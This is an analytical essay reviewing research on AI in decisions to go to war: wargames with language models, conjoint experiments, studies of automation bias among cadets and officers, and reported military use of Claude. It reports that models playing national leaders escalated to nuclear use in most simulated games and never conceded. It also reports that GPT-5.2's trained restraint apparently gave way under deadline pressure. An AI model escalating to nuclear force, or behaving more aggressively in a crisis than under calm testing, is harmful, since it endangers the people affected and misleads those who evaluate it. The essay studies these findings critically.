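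In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

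At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the available actions. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed off only a quarter of the time.

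All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's simulations. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. A rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing an action with a more extreme one then turned both choices into all-out war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that it didn't.

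GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons when there was no deadline, but won six of eight games with a deadline and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all eight. Payne suspects that safety training taught the model to prefer restraint, but that the prospect of certain defeat can override this preference. If so, testing a model in calm conditions may not show how it would behave in a crisis. The evidence comes from only a handful of games, however, and Payne concedes that each deadline came with its own scenario, so the effects of the deadline and the scenario can't be fully separated.

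The game's rules also explain part of the escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory automatically, and no rule rewarded a settlement. A human who wanted to win might never have conceded either. The instructions also encouraged escalation by describing one of the leaders as unpredictable, cunning and tolerant of risk, so when Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool", it was partly repeating its instructions.

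Payne replies that the models swapped sides and kept their distinctive patterns. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show what any of them would do in a game where both sides could gain from a compromise.

### Single decisions

A long game makes it hard to tell which fact caused a decision. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a simpler method, a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a description independently and measures how each one changes the average answer. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios, including a preventive war over suspected weapons of mass destruction and an assault on a breakaway island. Each cast the model as the leader of a nuclear-armed power. He added seven facts, each with a high and a low version, which made 128 combinations per scenario and 640 descriptions in all. GPT-4o-mini rated each description 100 times, from 0 (definitely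 don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

The average score was 35. Strong domestic support raised it by 25.6 points and a high probability of victory by 22.9. International condemnation lowered it by 8.9 points, heavy military casualties by 7.6, severe economic damage by 6.5 and heavy civilian casualties by 5.7. Together, the two factors that raised the score added about 48 points, and the four that lowered it subtracted about 29.

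The order of the costs may reflect the numbers that Chupilkin chose, so it doesn't show that the model gave civilian deaths the least weight. The invasion killed up to 5,000 civilians in the first month in the low version and at least 10,000 in the high version. Military casualties rose much more, from at most 1,000 to at least 10,000. One scenario is also worded strangely. The leader is supposed to defend Country B, an ally, but every description ends with the question of whether to order "an invasion of Country B". This scenario had the highest average score.

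Chupilkin repeated one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence, on four other models and calls the results remarkably consistent, but his figures differ substantially between models. The average score for willingness to invade was 2.1 for GPT-4o and 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A high probability of victory lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 7.7 points, and a closing window of opportunity raised it by 19.3 points. The window had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini in the main experiment. Domestic support raised the score of all five models, so that finding is the safest to generalise.

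Jensen and colleagues came closest to testing AI models as advisers. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named state in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 were crises, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the states and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of 380,560 responses.

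The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their crisis answers. ERNIE and GLM are both Chinese, so the developer's country doesn't explain the difference between them. Almost all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats. Actual nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of any model's answers and none of Claude's.

The models often gave different advice when given the same prompt again. All five answers to a crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, however. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and recommended no escalation most often, but it also recommended nuclear use most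 often.

The name of the state affected the recommendations even more than the choice of model did. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of recommendations for North Korea were nuclear, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states have different doctrines and Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most 8.3 percentage points.

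Four of the seven authors work at Scale AI, which sells planning tools to the Pentagon. The published results do little to promote such tools, and the authors released their scenarios and responses so others can check them.

### What the experiments show about planning tools

| Experiment | Situation | Models | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, January 2024 | Models act for eight invented nations | Several, all now old | Games over many turns | Most models escalated; nuclear use in rare cases |
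| Chupilkin, July 2025 | Model as leader decides whether to invade | GPT-4o-mini, plus four others on one scenario | 640 descriptions, 100 runs each | Average score 35 out of 100; domestic support adds 26 points, likely victory 23 |
| Drinkall, October 2025 | Model acts for six invented nations and selects targets in an air war | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | 90 simulations | Strikes on civilian targets in 17 to 67 per cent of simulations, depending on the model |
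| Payne, February 2026 | Models as leaders of two invented nuclear powers | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games; no concessions |
| Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 | Model recommends an action to a real state | Eight American and Chinese models | 380,560 responses | Nuclear threat or use in 8 to 23 per cent of crisis answers; all five runs agree on 43 per cent of crisis prompts |

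The last two rows seem to contradict each other. Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, while those of Jensen and colleagues almost never recommended it. This is partly because a model has many opportunities to use them in a single game. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, which makes some 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use, which is only about half the rate Payne found.

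Differences between models can't explain the rest of the gap, because GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's experiment but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the experiment by Jensen and colleagues. The remaining explanations are the rules, the leader's personality in the instructions, and the way one escalation led to another over several turns. A figure such as "95 per cent" therefore describes a model in a particular game and can't be used to estimate how often that model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government.

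Two findings hold across studies with very different designs. First, models differ greatly in how readily they recommend escalation, so an armed force that chooses a supplier is also choosing that tendency, whether or not anyone has measured it. Second, small changes to the question can change what a model recommends. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt changed the decision, and another experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

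It is much less certain that the models are more aggressive than people, because most of these experiments had no human participants. In one exception, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues write that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models' responses also shifted when the scenario changed. The comparison dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced most of the models in the table. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments to learn whether newer models are more or less cautious.

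Tests in which a language model plays a president are relevant to the simulation stage of planning. Critics often object that playing a president is not an adviser's job, and they are right about the drafting of options. But Thunderforge's designers promised wargames in which software agents interact, and in such a game a language model may well play the enemy leader. If that model threatens nuclear war three times as often when its country is called North Korea as when it is called the United States, every option against North Korea will look more dangerous. The commander would see only a higher risk score, which would not show whether the difference was realistic or an artefact of the training text.

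None of the five experiments tested how AI drafts options, because the researchers always supplied the list. A planning tool could do more harm by omitting a good option than by ranking a bad one too high, and these experiments can't detect an omission. Jensen and colleagues came close to testing this in one small check, in which they added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts and invited the models to propose something else. The models did so in 19 per cent of the crisis answers and 39 per cent of the others. They mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In arms control, all 14 proposals were for conditional cooperation, an option the specialists had left out.

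### Wider options or false confidence

The philosopher Karina Vold argues for using AI at this stage. Political leaders depend on senior officers to tell them what is possible and what it would risk, and those officers rely heavily on trained intuition, as 30 interviews with NATO commanders and staff officers confirmed. Intuition is fast and often good, but it involves mental shortcuts that fail in predictable ways, particularly when people are exhausted. Lack of time also limits the options. An American army handbook from 2023 allows a commander who is very short of time to have the staff develop only one course of action.

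Vold proposes that software screen a wide range of options, taking account of terrain, weather, civilians and the forces on both sides, and rank them so that staff can spend their time on the most promising few. It could also draw diagrams to help commanders picture the situation, or warn them when they are too tired to think clearly. She would treat the ranking as one more piece of evidence and leave the decision to the commander. She argues that such systems have potential benefits, but she leaves it to others to weigh these against the risks and doesn't recommend that armed forces adopt them.

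Her argument is strongest when a minister would otherwise see only one option. Even a mediocre second option gives the minister something to compare with the first, and the proposals for conditional cooperation suggest that a language model can supply options that specialists have overlooked. But a decision to start a war often depends on whether the neighbouring government will give in after its fuel depots burn, and most of the data she lists would reveal little about that. A staff can use maps and weather forecasts to work out whether a brigade can cross a river in March, but not to predict how that government will respond.

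Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics at the University of New South Wales, examines two tests from the just war tradition in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026). The tradition is a body of thought about when war is morally permissible. Under the two tests, a state shouldn't go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, and it shouldn't carry out a limited strike that is likely to escalate into open war. Renic thinks the danger is that both tests seem ideal for a computer, because applying them requires estimating probabilities.

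He acknowledges that leaders have overestimated their chances of victory for as long as wars have been fought, and that in 2022 both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. But he argues that more computing power can't solve the problem, because past wars offer no common measure of success. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and each definition would give a different probability. Will, morale and luck also affect the outcome, and nobody can measure them accurately beforehand.

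The simulation of the border town shows how a number can create false confidence. Suppose the town holds 95 per cent of the time if the neighbour backs down after a strike, and 40 per cent of the time if it fights on. If the developers assume a 60 per cent chance that it backs down, the overall chance of success is:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73

If the true chance of backing down is 30 per cent, the result falls to about 57 per cent. Running the simulation 10,000 times fixes the first figure to within about one percentage point, which makes it look precise. But every run uses the same guess about the neighbour, and more runs would not improve that guess.

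Renic worries more that such figures will crowd out moral and political questions. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the enemy body count and paid too little attention to the country's history and its people's will to fight. He argues that before the 2011 intervention in Libya, a decision-support system would surely have confirmed that NATO would win quickly. NATO did win, but the country then disintegrated. He also fears that working with such systems encourages people to act when they should wait.

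These examples support Renic less than he suggests. Officials in Vietnam misused statistics without any AI, so that case is evidence against trusting numbers in general, and a ban on AI wouldn't have helped. In Libya the fault lay in the objective. A staff that had entered "leave behind a functioning state" might have received a much gloomier forecast, although probably not a reliable one. Renic does show that a forecast depends mostly on the objective and the definition of success, and that a tool makes it easy to settle both in one line and then argue about the percentages.

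He and Vold reach different conclusions, but both want people to make the decision and both accept that human judgement often fails. They disagree about how a ranked list affects the people who read it, which an experiment could help settle. An armed force could give the same invented crisis to many planning teams and randomly assign each team to work without a tool, with a list of AI-drafted options, or with the same list plus scores and probabilities. Specialists who didn't know which team had used what could then judge how many genuinely different options each team considered, whether it discussed the aftermath of a victory, and whether it noticed a serious mistake planted in the top-ranked option.

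The results would support Vold if the teams with the tool considered more options and still caught the mistake, and Renic if those teams became more confident but no more accurate and stopped looking after the first item on the list.

Testing the probabilities would be harder, because there are few wars to test them against and a government carries out at most one of the options. But a planning tool also makes smaller predictions, such as whether the neighbour will mobilise its reserves within a week of a troop movement. An armed force could record hundreds of these during exercises and minor crises and compare them with what happened. If the tool did badly, there would be no reason to trust its estimate for a war. Good results would only modestly support that estimate, because a government that mobilises predictably in a minor crisis may behave quite differently once it fears for its survival.

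The experiment with planning teams could also show that both are partly right. If the list of options helped and the probabilities did harm, an armed force could keep the list and switch off the probabilities.

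## How officers and officials weigh AI advice

A risk score or a ranked list of options influences a decision only if the people who read it believe it. They may believe it too much, which is called automation bias, or reject it in favour of their own or another person's judgement even when the computer is more reliable, which is called algorithm aversion.

Automation bias can lead people to act or to do nothing. A cabinet that mobilises because its warning system raises a false alarm makes what researchers call an error of commission. If it ignores worrying cables from its ambassador because the system has raised no alarm, it makes an error of omission.

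Aversion to automated advice can be as deadly as overreliance on it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

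The right amount of weight depends on accuracy. Take an officer who has to decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile and gets it right 77 per cent of the time. A computer gets it right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the computer is:

0.90 × 0.23 / (0.90 × 0.23 + 0.10 × 0.77) ≈ 0.73

The officer should therefore usually defer to the computer. If the computer were right only half the time, the same calculation would give 0.23, and the officer should ignore it. A government considering a war rarely knows how accurate the officer or the computer is, so it can't tell how much deference would be too much.

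### What pushes people one way or the other

A heavy workload favours accepting AI advice because checking it takes time. An analyst who receives 60 alerts an hour and needs five minutes to check each one can check only 12, so she has to accept or dismiss the other 48 without checking. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that deliberation shrinks when a system produces recommendations faster than people can question them. Kahn and colleagues note that in the war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information within minutes that used to take hours or days. But time pressure doesn't determine which way people will err, since the Vincennes crew were also short of time and rejected the computer's output.

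A good record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Greater accuracy can still reduce the number of errors that get through. If a system errs once in 100 cases and its users catch half the errors, one bad output gets through in every 200 cases. A system that errs once in 1,000 cases lets through only one in 1,000 even if nobody checks it, but its users won't be prepared for that error.

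Knowledge of AI also affects how people weigh its advice, but the relationship is not linear. In an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested reliance directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had to go by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

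The cadet answered first, then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from the earlier nine-country study, which ran the same task in 2022.

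In the five easier rounds, participants could check every answer by eye. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and members of the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The intervals don't overlap, and the difference is fairly convincing even though it is based on only 20 mistakes by cadets.

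The reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training helps, since all West Point cadets learn about AI and about high-stakes decisions. But the cadets had also chosen a military career, and they took the test three years after the public, when chatbots had become familiar. The researchers argue that the delay matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. However, trust in an AI adviser might depend on such knowledge.

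Displayed confidence strongly influenced the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues treat the greater response to the tested adviser as good calibration, which it would be if the description indicated how accurate the advice was. In the experiment it didn't, because the researchers randomised the accuracy of the advice under both descriptions. A supplier could exploit the same habit by labelling a poor product "extensively tested".

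The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate aversion badly. The researchers count people as rejecting correct advice if they didn't change their answer, and seem to include those whose first answer was already correct. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials. The paper analyses 516, so it can't have left out the many trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed. The study is therefore only weak evidence on aversion, though it is good evidence on automation bias.

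### Serving personnel and strikes

Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike threatened heavy collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

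A comparison between human and machine sources can show which one people trust more, but not whether they trust either too much. Approving a bad recommendation from an officer is no better than approving the same one from a computer, and extra detail helps only if it lets people spot bad recommendations. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, but Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations increased misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

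People may also behave differently when researchers are watching. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) raised this objection and quoted the study's reference to reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an officer with no personal bias could still approve a bad target by following a rule that required too little confidence.

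### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces draw their generals and admirals. His own summary for Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* puts the sample at nearly 100. In October 2023 each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko used a conjoint design, the method that Chupilkin applied to language models, and varied nine features at random. After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, he found these average effects:

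| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of the lowest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

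On the original scale, the effect of civilian deaths is about 1.2 points and each of the others is under half a point. It made no clear difference whether the technology operated on land, in the air or in space, or which other countries had adopted it.

The article's title refers to the war room, but the officers judged a technology in a war already under way, and nobody asked them to accept or reject advice. Lushenko thinks similar considerations probably shape trust at every level of command, and he invites sceptics to test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. He acknowledges that a questionnaire can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. His results help predict which systems senior officers will resist, but an officer who rates a technology lower for killing civilians may still overlook an assumption that keeps those deaths out of a forecast.

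People's stated trust in AI can be a poor guide to how they act on its advice. The West Point cadets scored 0.61 on an index of trust in AI and the young members of the public 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. In November 2023 Lushenko put his questions to nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and tolerated lower accuracy, particularly when it helped the mission. These cadets never had to act on a mistaken recommendation, so their answers do not show whether they would follow wrong advice more often than those at West Point.

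The same caution applies to officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 national security experts, found urgent concerns about catastrophic risks, the use of AI in nuclear systems and unprepared policymakers. An expert who shares these concerns may still accept an AI-generated summary without checking it when busy.

### Closer to the decision to go to war

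In *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) surveyed American national security experts in two experiments about crises between states. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

Whether such caution is wise depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, so hesitating to strike would usually be right. But in a tense crisis most alarms may be real, and a government that discounted one just because it came from a machine could lose the time it needed to disperse its aircraft or reinforce the border.

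Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also asked the experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon used AI than if only humans operated it. A government may therefore hesitate to act on its own AI yet react more harshly to accidents involving another state's. In Erskine's policy report, Ashley Deeks argues that states should be reluctant to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people, because adversaries may forgive human error more readily. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which used crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, also predicts that information about AI capabilities will influence how states manage escalation.

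Some of these findings plausibly apply to a cabinet: military users don't automatically defer to a machine, claims about how it was tested affect how much weight they give it, and the source of an analysis can change experts' willingness to use force. Even the last result needs to be replicated, because Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg published it a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The error rates for cadets identifying aircraft don't carry over to ministers weighing a forecast of an adversary's intentions. A cadet can check an aircraft against three features, but ministers have nothing similar to check the forecast against. Ministers may also argue for days and ask for other assessments, while a cadet decides alone in a few seconds. The ministers' discussion could expose a bad forecast or entrench it. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), AI can challenge leaders' assumptions when they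 use it effectively, but it may also make groupthink worse.

Leaders also have political motives that a test with aircraft can't reproduce. A prime minister who already wants a strike may accept a machine's recommendation to attack but dismiss its recommendation to wait. To an observer, the first response would look like automation bias and the second like algorithm aversion, although neither recommendation had affected the prime minister's decision.

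Scepticism also cannot help with options that never reach the minister, who can distrust every option on a planning tool's short list and still not know what it left out. In classic automation bias, as War on the Rocks (2026) explains, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. But a workflow that prioritises speed can narrow the choice before the commander knows there is one to make.

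### Do fluent models look like reasoning advisers?

The people in these experiments weighed labels, identifications and target information. A page of well-written argument from a language model is more persuasive. Erskine and Miller think this fluency misleads people. The models appear to deliberate, understand and reflect on their own mistakes, but Erskine and Miller argue that the models can do none of these things and don't seek the truth. In their view, the appearance leads users to mistake the output for considered judgement and stop looking for the faults of a statistical system, which adds to the deference that automation bias already produces. Leaders may even come to see the model as an agent that can share responsibility for a war.

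This combines a claim about users with a claim about models, and each needs its own evidence. The claim about users is plausible but largely untested in this setting. The Israeli experiment gives it some indirect support, because if personnel approve more strikes when the information comes from a person, they might also approve more when it comes from software that seems more like a person. The West Point result suggests otherwise, since cadets treated human and AI advisers almost alike.

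The claim about models is more doubtful. Knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't reveal which problems it can solve, just as knowing that a chess program does arithmetic doesn't reveal how well it plays. The way to find out whether a model reasons well enough for a particular job is to test it, preferably on new problems to which the testers know the answers. Perry takes this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the US Air Force's fellowship programme, which scores language models for military decision support on character, competence and control, and finds "No Saints, but Some Serious Contenders".

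Even if a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, as Erskine and Miller could reply, a minister mainly needs to know how often such assessments are right and whether the model flags the uncertain ones. Testers can measure both. The models won't always do well. Those that Jensen and colleagues tested changed their answers more often than would be acceptable in a human adviser.

Models are hardest to test on decisions to go to war, where testing would matter most, because there are so few past decisions to test them on. A capable model can also be given a task it is unsuited to. *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, an opinion piece in The Insider, argues that the main danger of military AI is human incompetence, because officials choose the suppliers, systems and tasks and tend to overestimate new technology.

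Erskine and Miller's practical warning holds even if they underrate the models. If people check accurate systems less, they will put more trust in a model that reasons well than in a clumsy one, including on questions where the better model has no track record.

### When the system writes the first draft

An analyst who writes an assessment from scratch has to decide which reports to believe. She may notice that two of them came from the same source, or try an explanation and abandon it when a date doesn't fit. She does little of this when she corrects a finished draft. Correcting mainly requires her to notice what is wrong or missing, an ability she probably gained by writing her own drafts. Planners face the same problem, because working out by hand how a brigade would get its fuel teaches them which plans are unrealistic.

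The loss of skill could stay hidden for years. Senior staff who learned the work before the tool arrived would keep catching its mistakes, and the finished assessments might even improve. Mistakes would start to get through when people who had only edited the tool's drafts replaced those senior staff.

Erskine's report attributes this to automation bias, because people who accept outputs without question become less likely to use or maintain their own expertise. Karina Vold, who favours AI support for planners, warns in the same report of "moral and cognitive atrophy". She adds that a tool can become so much a part of how someone thinks that changing or losing it impairs the person. Neil Renic fears that leaders will lose wisdom as well as skill, because fast and falsely confident advice dulls their sense of how tragic violence is.

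The experiments with cadets and senior officers can't test these arguments, because the cadets finished in a median of 12 minutes and Lushenko's data come from a single point in time. To measure a loss of skill, an intelligence service would have to test analysts without the tool before they adopted it and again a year or two later, and compare them with colleagues who had never used it. It would also have to score their unaided work separately from the work they did with the tool. A service might accept some loss of skill if the tool led to better assessments, but the loss would matter if an enemy poisoned the data or cut the network.

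Every cadet in the West Point experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and this safeguard gave each of them a judgement to defend. A drafting tool removes the safeguard, because an analyst can open a finished draft before forming her own judgement. The cadets' figure of 8.3 per cent may well be too low for her.

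## The political system: leaders, cabinets and legislatures

An analyst who corrects a machine's draft knows that a machine wrote it, but the prime minister who later acts on the finished assessment probably doesn't, and neither do the members of parliament who vote on it.

### How an AI output reaches a leader

Suppose a model estimates a 30 per cent chance that the army across the border will attack within a month. An analyst puts the figure in a paragraph with an agent's report and a satellite photograph, and her agency issues the paragraph as its own judgement. In London, the Joint Intelligence Committee combines it with papers from other agencies. An official shortens the result to one page for the prime minister, and the rest of the cabinet hears only that the agencies consider an attack a real possibility. No one meant to hide the model's role, but it was among the details people left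 out because the next reader had no time for them.

Several officials read an assessment before it reaches the leader and cabinet, but each adds protection only by checking it. If three readers each independently catch half of all errors, one error in eight gets through, but if the second and third assume the first has checked the assessment, half do. Pfaff proposes that analysts mark what AI contributed, which would help only if every official who shortened the assessment kept the mark.

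A leader who saw the mark might not know what to ask. *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from Ashley Deeks's 2025 book, describes interviews by the staff of a congressional commission on AI. Many officials, some senior, freely admitted that they didn't understand basic AI concepts. The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, so officials have probably learned something since. But Deeks also quotes Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, as observing that senior officials must judge technologies that didn't exist when they were educated, and that most never catch up.

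### When two agencies bring different numbers

Suppose the intelligence service's model puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent and the defence ministry's model puts it at 10 per cent. The obvious compromise is 30 per cent, which may be badly wrong. If 5 per cent of such crises normally end in an attack, both models have found signs of danger. The intelligence service's evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by 19, and the defence ministry's by about 2.1. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the combined odds are:

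(1/19) × 19 × 2.1 ≈ 2.1

That is a probability of about 68 per cent, higher than either agency's figure. But if both models use the same photographs, this calculation counts the photographs twice, and the right answer depends on which model interprets them better. The figures may not conflict, because one agency may count a border raid as an attack while the other counts only an invasion. A prime minister can't tell from the two numbers which situation applies.

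Officials could investigate why the models disagree by running each on the other agency's data. If the defence ministry's model also returns about 50 per cent when given the intelligence service's data, the agencies disagree mainly because their data differ. If it still returns 10 per cent, the models or their definitions differ. But rival agencies may refuse to share their data, and a crisis may leave no time for the test.

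Human experts can also explain their disagreements to outsiders. In 2002 the CIA believed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, while specialists at the US Energy Department thought the tubes were better suited to rockets. The specialists could explain why, and the October intelligence estimate recorded the dispute. Deeks includes such tension between agencies among the checks on the executive that AI may weaken. This could happen if both agencies license the same language model, because the leader would then see a shared mistake as agreement.

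### What is known about Iran and Venezuela

No published account shows that an AI output influenced a government's choice to use force in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from two American operations in 2026. *US military used Claude for strikes in Iran despite Trump's criticism* (Goreja, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Anthropic's Claude to analyse intelligence, identify possible targets and simulate combat for the strikes on Iran. The military also used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises reports by the Washington Post and the Guardian that Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, which suggested and ranked hundreds of targets.

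There is strong evidence that AI helped to carry out the war after Donald Trump had ordered the attack. Several newspapers reported it, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said publicly that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, published in November 2026, cites an air force general who credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews within two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

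The intelligence analysis and the combat simulations are more ambiguous, because the military could have done either before the order. The Business Times column *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) objects that nobody has disclosed what the "intelligence assessments" involved and that nobody has to. The Venezuela raid lasted one night, and a forecast of whether such a raid will succeed is close to advice on whether to order it. It is therefore easier to imagine that Claude influenced the decision in Venezuela than in Iran, but even less is public about what it did in Venezuela.

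AI can also affect a leader who never reads its advice. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. A president may be more willing to start a war if AI makes his own forces look unbeatable. Feldstein is offering an interpretation, though, and presents no evidence of what Trump believed in February.

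### Misplaced responsibility

Toni Erskine argues that AI advice would weaken the legal and moral rules that restrain states from going to war. In Erskine's policy report she names two ways this could happen. One is the risk of misplaced responsibility, which can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Only an agent that can understand its duties, reflect on its reasons and act on them can be responsible for restraint.
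2. Existing AI systems can't do this.
3. Leaders who rely on these systems will nevertheless feel that the systems carry part of the responsibility.
4. Leaders who feel less responsible for a war are readier to start it.

If all four are true, relying on AI will make some wars seem more permissible than they are.

In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) defends the first two premises. She argues that states and other formal organisations, as well as human beings, can be moral agents because they deliberate and can examine their own conduct, but that current machines lack this "reflexive autonomy". Someone with a higher opinion of language models could still accept what her argument requires, since nobody could meaningfully hold a model to account for a war.

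The third and fourth premises are claims about psychology, and the evidence for them is thin. Erskine and Miller suggest that leaders' belief in the machine's agency may be "wishful", which is plausible because the belief would be convenient for them. David Leslie, a professor of ethics who has watched demonstrations of military AI, warns of "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from a strike because they left the thinking to a machine. But he was talking about targeting, and he was giving a warning rather than reporting a measurement. The security experts whom Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg surveyed were less willing to use force when AI had analysed the intelligence, which suggests the opposite effect.

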